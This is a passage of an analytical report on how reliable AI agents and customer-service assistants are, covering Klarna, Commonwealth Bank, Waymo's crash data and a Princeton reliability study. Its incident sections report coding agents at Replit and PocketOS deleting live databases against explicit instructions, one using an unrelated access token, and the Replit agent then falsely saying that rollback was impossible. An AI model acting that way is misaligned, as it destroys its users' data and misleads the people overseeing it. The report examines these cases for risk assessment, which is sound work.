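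The last row is the easiest to leave vague. After a clean 15-day silent run, the retailer should write that the evidence supports a severe failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 requests, and that it is relying on the payment limits for the remaining factor of ten. If it later accepts requests in Portuguese, it should record that nobody has tested the system on them.

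## What customer-service and agent deployments have shown

Companies that use AI systems for customer service have mostly published figures on workload, speed and savings. They have said much less about how often the systems give customers wrong answers. Two of the best-known companies later revised their plans.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees and matched its staff on customer satisfaction. It also said the assistant was more accurate than staff, that repeat inquiries had fallen 25%, and that customers resolved their requests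 in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit, according to Fortune (2024).

In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Finextra reports that Klarna was by then testing a scheme in which people answered customers remotely, with flexible hours like those of Uber drivers. Siemiatkowski said the many headlines describing this as a retreat from AI were wrong and that Klarna was giving its AI assistant more work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. By November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reports. In February 2026 the company still expected to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, by not replacing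 people who leave, according to Fortune (2026).

These statements are compatible, because an assistant can save money on many simple requests while customers with harder ones get worse service. But Klarna gave no figure for the lower quality, which might mean wrong answers, long waits for a person, or both.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a plan to replace 45 customer service roles with an AI voice bot on its inquiries line. In July 2025 it had told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including those 45, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bank said AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. But the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were rising and that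 managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the 45 jobs redundant, and it let the affected staff stay.

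The bank's figure and the union's account could both be true. If customers wanted to make 3,000 more calls a week and the bot handled 2,000, staff would still receive 1,000 more than before. To plan its staffing, the bank needed to forecast how many calls staff would still have to take. The reversal is good evidence that it forecast poorly, but little can be inferred from it about how often the bot gave callers the right answer.

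### What a resolution rate counts

Suppliers of customer-service agents often advertise a resolution rate, which is usually the share of conversations that the AI system finishes without a person. Some suppliers count only customers who confirm that they got what they needed, while others also count those who stop replying. Two related measures are containment, the share of contacts that stay within the automated system, and deflection, the share that never reach staff. CX Foundation (2026) warns that customers' experience suffers when a company treats these cost measures as its goal.

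A day's work by the refund agent might look like this:

| What happens | Requests | Does it count as resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides correctly | 1,640 | Yes |
| The agent denies a valid refund, and the customer gives up | 30 | Usually |
| The agent pays a refund the customer isn't owed | 20 | Yes |
| The agent denies a valid refund, and the customer writes again the next day | 10 | Often, if each conversation counts separately |
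| The agent passes the case to a clerk | 300 | No |

The agent's resolution rate is 85%, or 1,700 of 2,000 requests. Those 1,700 include 60 wrong decisions, three times the retailer's limit. The other 300 requests were handed over to a clerk, which lowers the rate even though the agent may be right to hand over doubtful cases. If the retailer hides the button for reaching a person and 100 of those 300 customers give up, the resolution rate rises to 90%, but no more customers get the right answer.

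*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey of 1,001 American adults. More than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away. About 85% said they were likely to accept one that resolved their problem nine times out of ten. At that rate, the refund agent would leave 200 customers a day without a resolution. Parloa, which sells AI customer-service agents, commissioned the survey, and people's answers about an imagined system may not match how they would treat a real one.

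Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence of accuracy than a resolution rate would be, because people who receive a wrong answer often come back. But the drop could be from 20% to 15% or from 4% to 3%, and it doesn't account for customers who never write back. If the assistant takes the simpler chats, it will also have fewer repeat inquiries and shorter conversations than the staff even if it is no better at the work. Only a random audit of finished conversations would show the error rate.

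### Measured benefits

The most convincing benefits that companies report are in speed and cost, which are easy to measure. Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, connected an agent to live data from its machines so that technicians could ask questions in plain language. According to Lorica, this cut the time for a diagnosis from 20 minutes to about 20 seconds in an internal benchmark.

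Most of this gain would remain even with a fair number of errors. If one answer in ten were wrong and the technician then had to spend the usual 20 minutes on the diagnosis, the average time would still be only 2 minutes 20 seconds. This assumes that the technician notices wrong answers before acting on them, and a 20-second diagnosis leaves little time to question the answer.

Other deployments also keep people in charge of the result. DBS, a bank in Singapore, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but its staff are responsible for the final analysis. Deploying an agent can also require long preparation. Tottenham Hotspur, the English football club, spent about two years combining customer records and replacing separate systems before it launched an agent to answer fans' questions.

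Lorica warns that most published results come from suppliers or the companies themselves. Failed projects also tend to end without a public announcement. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company, found that 88% of its own AI trials had never reached widespread use.

### The Replit deletion

An agent that can change live systems can do more damage in one step than a chatbot can with a wrong answer. Two deletions by agents, in July 2025 and April 2026, are unusually well documented because the people affected described them publicly.

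Replit sells a service in which an AI agent builds software from a user's plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out and had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune reported.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes, and Lemkin recovered the records himself. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the application was a demonstration but held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

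The missing safeguard was separate databases for test and live data. Replit used one database for previews, tests and the live application, so an agent still building the application could reach the live records. The freeze did not block that access, because the software still let the agent run commands during the freeze. SaaStr reports that Replit has since given each application separate databases for development and live use, and that by default its agent can reach only the development one.

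When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. Many news reports repeated this, but it is weak evidence of the cause because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and this agent had also been wrong about the rollback.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, at work on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened next:

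1. The agent found that its login details did not match, and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. To do so, it needed an access token, a kind of password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses.
3. It sent Railway a single deletion command. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

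Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data about two days after the deletion, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. It apparently recovered all of the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

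Crane and Railway agree on the command but disagree about the tokens and the backups. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations, so every token had full power. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, such as those limited to a single project, but concedes that the setup process made the broadest kind easiest to create. Crane also believed that the command had deleted the backups along with the volume. Abdelwahab says it only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

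A delay would have prevented most of the harm. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has extended the 48-hour delay to those commands and to backups. PocketOS could also have protected itself by storing a recent backup with another company and keeping the token out of the agent's reach.

In both cases, the data could be recovered, but the owner did not know that when it disappeared. Lemkin believed the agent, and Crane waited more than 30 hours for a definite answer from Railway. Both would have known if they had practiced a recovery beforehand.

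### A disputed outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon coding agent called Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud business two months earlier. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard's account of the report.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the event affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud business. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

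Amazon did not deny that AI tools were involved in the December event but called their involvement a coincidence, The Decoder reports. The dispute is mainly over whether to blame the agent or the permissions a person gave it. For someone deciding whether to use such an agent, both are part of the system being assessed. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check that, an outsider would need to know how many changes Amazon's engineers make with and without AI tools, and how many of each go wrong.

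### What an incident can prove

One documented incident is enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen. It can also expose a missing safeguard, so owners of similar systems can check for the same gap. Replit and Railway both changed their products within days or weeks of their incidents.

A failure rate can't be calculated from known incidents alone, because nobody has counted the uses that ended well. Suppose ten cases of coding agents deleting live data become public in a year. If agents with access to live data carried out a million jobs that year, the rate would be 1 in 100,000, and if they carried out 100 million, it would be 1 in 10 million. If only one deletion in twenty becomes public, the true rate is twenty times higher in either case. The number of incidents may also rise only because more people are using agents.

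The cases that become public are not typical either. Lemkin and Crane both run companies and posted their stories on X, where the posts spread widely. A company that recovers by restoring a backup has little reason to tell anyone, and successful database changes don't attract coverage.

Incident collections have these gaps too. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, based its PocketOS entry on press reports. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. A similar OECD entry, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, describes how Claude Code deleted a website's live systems and backups during a server move. This second case supports the conclusion that the PocketOS deletion was not a freak event, but counting permanent losses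 would require checking whether each owner recovered the data.

Incidents are much more informative when the number of uses is known. Suppose the refund agent causes one severe failure in its first ten days, during which it handles 20,000 requests. An agent exactly at the limit of 1 in 100,000 would have about an 18% chance of at least one severe failure over that many requests, so the retailer could not conclude that the agent exceeds its limit. The retailer should still pause the release and look for the cause. Three severe failures in the same ten days would be strong evidence that the agent exceeds its limit, because an agent at the limit would have only about a 0.1% chance of three or more.

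### How organisations use agents

Surveys can show how organisations handle these risks, but not how often their agents fail. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Melissa Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the interviews and on 86 survey responses about systems in use or in pilot trials.

Most of these organisations gave their agents little freedom. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. About half served the organisation's own employees, a setting where mistakes usually do less harm and experts are close by. Of the 20 teams, 16 gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting it plan its own. One team's agent investigated faults in live software and wrote reports for engineers, but could not change anything.

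The evaluation methods were much less formal than those in the earlier sections. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on expert opinion, user feedback or comparisons between versions in live use. Only 39% of the surveyed systems had been compared with existing software or with people doing the same work. Some teams found that a newer model broke their agent, so they kept the older model running alongside it.

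The developers struggled most with reliability, and the restrictions explain how they could deploy their agents anyway. Of the developers who had considered alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, and some teams said an agent that took minutes was still ten times as fast as people.

The sample has clear weaknesses. Melissa Pan and colleagues found many of the participants through their own professional networks, and teams with a working product were probably more willing to talk. Every survey question was optional, so some results are based on few answers, including the finding that 74% of systems rely on people to check their output, which is based on 31. Even if those were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The data date from April to November 2025, before the current models. The researchers are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which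 could provide the error rates that interviews cannot.

A more recent survey suggests that companies have become more cautious. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked companies whether they let agents make some changes to live systems with automatic tests but no human review, or plan to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among companies that use autonomous agents, the share answering yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed such changes, but only for low-risk agents or low-risk changes, and 24% were working towards it. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

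This is weak evidence of a change within one month. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at companies with autonomous agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points before accounting for any bias. VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, and they were readers or panel members who chose to take part. The share who made the final decision on AI purchases rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. That does not explain the fall, because the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

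The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the two surveys may well have reached different kinds of company. That difference could explain some of the fall in trust.

In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI systems before release reported at least one failure that reached customers in the past year after the system had passed the tests. This is the share of companies with any such failure, so it doesn't show how often their systems fail. The refund agent's company would be included even if the agent met both of its limits, which allow about seven severe failures a year and more than 7,000 ordinary ones.

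### Why Waymo can publish a failure rate

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has much stronger evidence about its failures than any of these companies. It publishes both how many miles its cars drive without a human driver and the crashes they are in. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, shows why both figures are necessary. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell.

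By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
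| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on only about three serious crashes, as implied by Waymo's percentages, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true rate could be almost three times as high, but that would still be about 85% below the human rate. The total distance is close to the 275 million miles without a death in the RAND calculation for self-driving cars. But Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show how its rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers.

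Police records miss many crashes between human drivers, so for the comparison of all injuries, Waymo raised the human rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

An outside study reached a similar result by a different method. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that insurers fund. Its researchers read reports of 736 self-driving car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles,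 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to the company's own figure.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven few miles. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but for injury crashes only, over a longer period and against human rates adjusted for the streets where its cars drive most. A claim that the cars are safer therefore needs to specify the kind of crash and the place.

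Several conditions made these comparisons possible. Miles are easy to count, and the cars record every one. Federal rules require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars, and a regulator can investigate if the reports look incomplete. Injuries and open airbags can be counted the same way whether a person or a computer was driving. States have collected crash and mileage data on human drivers for decades. Waymo's cars also drive enough to produce useful numbers, and anyone can download the company's data and repeat the calculation.

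Companies don't have to publish how many miles their driverless cars travel, and IIHS notes that Waymo is the only one that does. Other companies must also report their crashes, but without the mileage, outsiders can't tell whether their cars crash often or rarely. Outsiders likewise can't tell how often coding agents fail.

Even Waymo's evidence covers only the conditions in which its cars have driven. The human rates leave out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars stay on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures also combine several years of driving by different versions of the software, so they describe the service's record better than the latest version's. Waymo uses a written safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and later uses the crash data to check whether that decision was right.

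A company with an AI customer-service agent could meet most of the same conditions. It already counts its cases, and it can define a wrong decision the same way for the agent and its staff. It would have to audit a random sample of decisions from both, since no law requires it to report wrong refunds as Waymo must report crashes. It could then publish the number of cases decided, cases audited and errors found for each.

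## Whether more capable systems close the gap

An upgrade can reduce an agent's mistakes and still widen the gap between its actual reliability and what people expect. Suppose the refund agent's failure rate falls from 5% to 2%, while the rate its manager assumes falls from 4% to 0.5%. The agent used to fail slightly more often than the manager assumed, and now it fails four times as often as assumed. Whether better models close the gap therefore depends both on how much failure rates fall on a fixed task and on whether people raise their expectations or hand over tasks before the evidence justifies it.

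### How the Princeton study measures reliability

The most detailed evidence on failure rates comes from a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were GAIA's 165 questions for general assistants and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors.

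They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with a 20% chance of a fault on each tool call. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then read the records and graded any broken rules.

From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups, each on a scale where 1 is best:

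| Group | Measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Outcome: the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Tool faults, data formats, wording | Success rate under the change, divided by the normal rate and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Brier score: 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
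| Safety | Compliance, harm | Share of tasks with no broken rule; 1 minus the average severity in tasks that have one |

The calibration score is 1 minus the average difference between stated confidence and actual success. The discrimination score is the chance that the system was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The overall reliability index is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The index excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

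The outcome formula corrects an earlier version in the preprint. If the refund agent approves a valid refund in all five runs, or denies it in all five, that request scores 1. Four approvals in five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. According to Princeton University, the preprint's formula overestimated the variation between runs, so any task with mixed results scored zero, whether the agent failed once in five runs or twice.

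### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models became far more capable over two years but "only slightly more reliable". The table below shows some of the scores behind this conclusion. The GAIA figures come from Princeton University's *Provider*, which lists results for Google's models, and *Benchmark*. The others come from the university's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

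| Model and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench** | | | | | | |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| **GAIA** | | | | | | |
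| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Compliance on τ-bench improved most. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 6%. GPT-5.5's violations were still serious, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. A refund agent that handled 2,000 requests a day and broke a rule on 6% of them would do so about 120 times a day.

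Rewording a task lowered several models' performance, especially on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

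Discrimination matters to anyone who hands doubtful cases to staff. On GAIA, it fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is not far above guessing. Suppose the refund agent makes 100 errors a day and passes its 400 least confident cases to clerks. If the confidence scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, the clerks would receive about 55 of the errors at a discrimination of 0.77 and about 27 at 0.57.

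The newer model could still be the better choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed on 21% of the GAIA questions, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the refund agent's errors fell in the same proportion, from 100 to 39, about 28 would not be handed over, compared with 45 before. Handing over cases would become less useful, but fewer customers would get a wrong answer.

### What the scores conceal

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. This is why Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.76, almost as high as GPT-5.5, even though it completed only a fifth of the τ-bench tasks.

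The published τ-bench scores for these models fit three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 and any other task scores 1. GPT-5.5's 0.829 therefore means that 5 of the 26 tasks had mixed results, and its accuracy narrows down how the other 21 divide:

| Number of tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
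| Mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Failed every time | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

This is a large improvement in how dependably the models do tasks correctly, though the consistency score barely reflects it. But the number of tasks with mixed results hardly fell. Those tasks account for 8 to 14 of Claude 3 Haiku's 62 failed runs and 7 to 10 of GPT-5.5's 16. Better models removed most of the failures on tasks that failed every time, which a tester could have identified and assigned to staff, but left about as many scattered failures as before. This pattern comes from only 26 tasks, so it is worth looking for elsewhere but is not yet established.

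A similar calculation works for GAIA. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the average chance of succeeding twice in a row is:

accuracy − (1 − consistency)/4

This gives about 46% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates are slightly high because they square success rates from only a few runs, but the rise is clear. GPT-5.5 reaches only 53%, although it succeeds on 63% of single attempts.

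How far reliability seems to lag behind accuracy also depends on how improvement is measured. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose by 59 percentage points, while the reliability index rose by only 0.19. But the index started at 0.70, so it could rise by at most 0.30. The shortfall from a perfect score shrank by 74% for accuracy and by a little over 60% for reliability. The evidence for a lag is stronger on GAIA, where the shortfall shrank by 61% for accuracy and 38% for reliability between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

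Rabanser and colleagues designed the measures to be independent of accuracy, but the predictability scores still depend on it. An agent that said it was 90% confident after every task would have calibration scores of 0.31, 0.70 and 0.89 at the accuracies of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. The models' actual scores were 0.33, 0.73 and 0.89. Rising accuracy alone could therefore explain their better calibration on τ-bench, without any improvement in self-assessment. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's calibration score of 0.88 is well above the 0.73 that a constant 90% would earn, so the model must have stated lower confidence there.

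The Brier score has the same weakness, and it accounts for about five-sixths of the index's rise from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. This helps explain why average accuracy and average reliability are correlated at about 0.92 across the 15 models. A buyer would rank the models in nearly the same order by accuracy alone as by the index.

### The argument that capability is enough

Some would say reliability needs no separate measurement, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can accurately report complete confidence. Under the consistency formula, an agent with an average accuracy of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

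Better systems also tend to succeed at tasks that stay fixed. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. Princeton University's *HAL* declares it solved, after a run with Claude Opus 4.5 and corrections to the grading. METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates, which implies that failure rates on tasks of a fixed length are falling. If horizons grow tenfold a year and the logistic curve relating success to task length keeps the shape it had for GPT-5, the failure rate on short tasks falls by a factor of about 6.5 a year. With Claude Opus 4.6's flatter curve, it falls by a factor of about four.

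Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfectly accurate agent but think it has little practical use now. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep replacing solved benchmarks with harder ones. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, for example, a set of 122 long professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9% and GPT-6 Astra completes 42.6%. Rabanser and colleagues add that two equally accurate agents can still differ in how predictable their failures are.

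The point about harder benchmarks is sound for the field as a whole but weaker for someone with a fixed task. If the retailer keeps using its agent for the same refund work, it can benefit from years of progress, because refunds do not get harder when researchers write harder tests.

In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they could be wrong, since people may tolerate even completely unpredictable errors once these make up only 1% of results. They disagree with this view for cases where an agent acts alone and the stakes are high. In those cases, they think reliability stops being a separate concern only at an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

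If the refund agent is 99% accurate, staff can correct its 20 ordinary errors a day wherever they occur, so the retailer has little reason to care whether those errors are predictable. But 99% accuracy does not show that the agent meets the separate limit on severe errors.

Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They expect slower progress, with each tenfold reduction in failures about as hard as the one before. Even on that assumption, the forecast depends heavily on which earlier model is used as the starting point. The failure rate on τ-bench fell from 79.5% to 20.5% in the 25 months between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach 1%. At the pace between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, it would take about 20 months. Neither forecast is very reliable, since each is based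 on only two models and 26 tasks.

### The study's limits and later evidence

Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each. The choice of scaffold could greatly affect the results. On the hard version of CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with one scaffold and 33% with another, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, and 78% with Claude Code, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Rabanser and colleagues used the scaffold with the 33% score, a general-purpose one, for GAIA. Some of the inconsistency on GAIA may therefore come from the scaffold, and a better one might remove it even with the same model.

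The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement of other models' behaviour. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, objects that nobody has established how reliable that judge is. It also questions the equal weights in the index, since a bank would care far more about harm than about steady running costs. It adds that the index counts the same improvement twice if some of the measures rise and fall together. The calibration arithmetic above supports that concern. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measures is subjective, and they fixed their list before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it.

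The Princeton study includes no models from the second half of 2026. Other tests offer partial evidence about those models, and some of the results are worse than the Princeton study would suggest. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing for AI systems, gave agents 711 workplace tasks five times each and checked the final database. In Toloka's *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points below GPT-5.5 in all four comparisons at matched settings. GPT-5.5 had scored 3 points above GPT-5.4.

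Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* also compared 18 models on how many business tasks they completed in all five attempts. The best, GPT-5.5, completed 52%. Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that agents need more testing, but Thinkingbox's results support the same conclusion, since GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded on fewer single attempts than GPT-5.4.

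On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra completed 231 of the 507 tasks every time, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. It was much more consistent than GPT-5.4 even though its average was lower, the reverse of what Rabanser and colleagues found in earlier models. Most of its failures were on tasks it never passed, so the scattered failures that persisted on τ-bench may not always persist in stronger models.

Failure rates on a fixed task have fallen a long way since 2024, though not with every release. A retailer that skipped testing because the new model was more capable could have bought a worse refund agent.

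### What people expect of a stronger system

Expected reliability is harder to measure than failure rates, and the best-known experiments used models that are now old. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, compared successive models in several families. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer. Larger models with more training answered more questions correctly but also gave more plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers often missed errors on difficult questions. Users could not rely on the models completely at any level of difficulty.

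Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people extend their trust from one task to another in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people how a person or a language model had done on one question, then asked whether the same person or model would get a different question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. People were better at predicting other people than at predicting language models. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

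The refund agent shows how that can happen even when the stronger model is better at everything:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on simple returns | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Failure rate on lost-parcel claims | 10% | 6% |
| Work the manager assigns | 1,900 simple returns | 1,900 simple returns and 100 lost-parcel claims |
| Failures a day | 9.5 | 11.7 |
| Failure rate on assigned work | 0.5% | 0.59% |

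The weaker agent does badly in the demonstration, so the manager doesn't give it lost-parcel claims. The stronger one easily handles a complicated return, and the manager concludes that it can handle a lost parcel too, as a person who could handle that return probably could. The retailer is still better off with the stronger agent if the clerks who would otherwise decide the 100 claims would get more than about 2% of them wrong.

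How an answer is explained also affects how much people trust it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own uncertainty, people were better at judging whether the answers were right. If newer agents write more polished explanations, users could therefore expect more of them even if they are no more accurate.

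None of these experiments shows how people judge the models of late 2026. Rabanser and colleagues say it is an open question whether users perceive an agent's reliability accurately. They suggest that users might trust an agent too much because it writes fluently, or too little because of well-publicised failures.

Surveys suggest more distrust of AI than people's behaviour does. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. In VentureBeat's surveys, companies became less willing to let agents change live systems without review. Yet Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten of its requests for permission. People can distrust AI in general and still approve a specific request, so a survey of attitudes is poor evidence of how often someone assumes AI will fail at a particular task.

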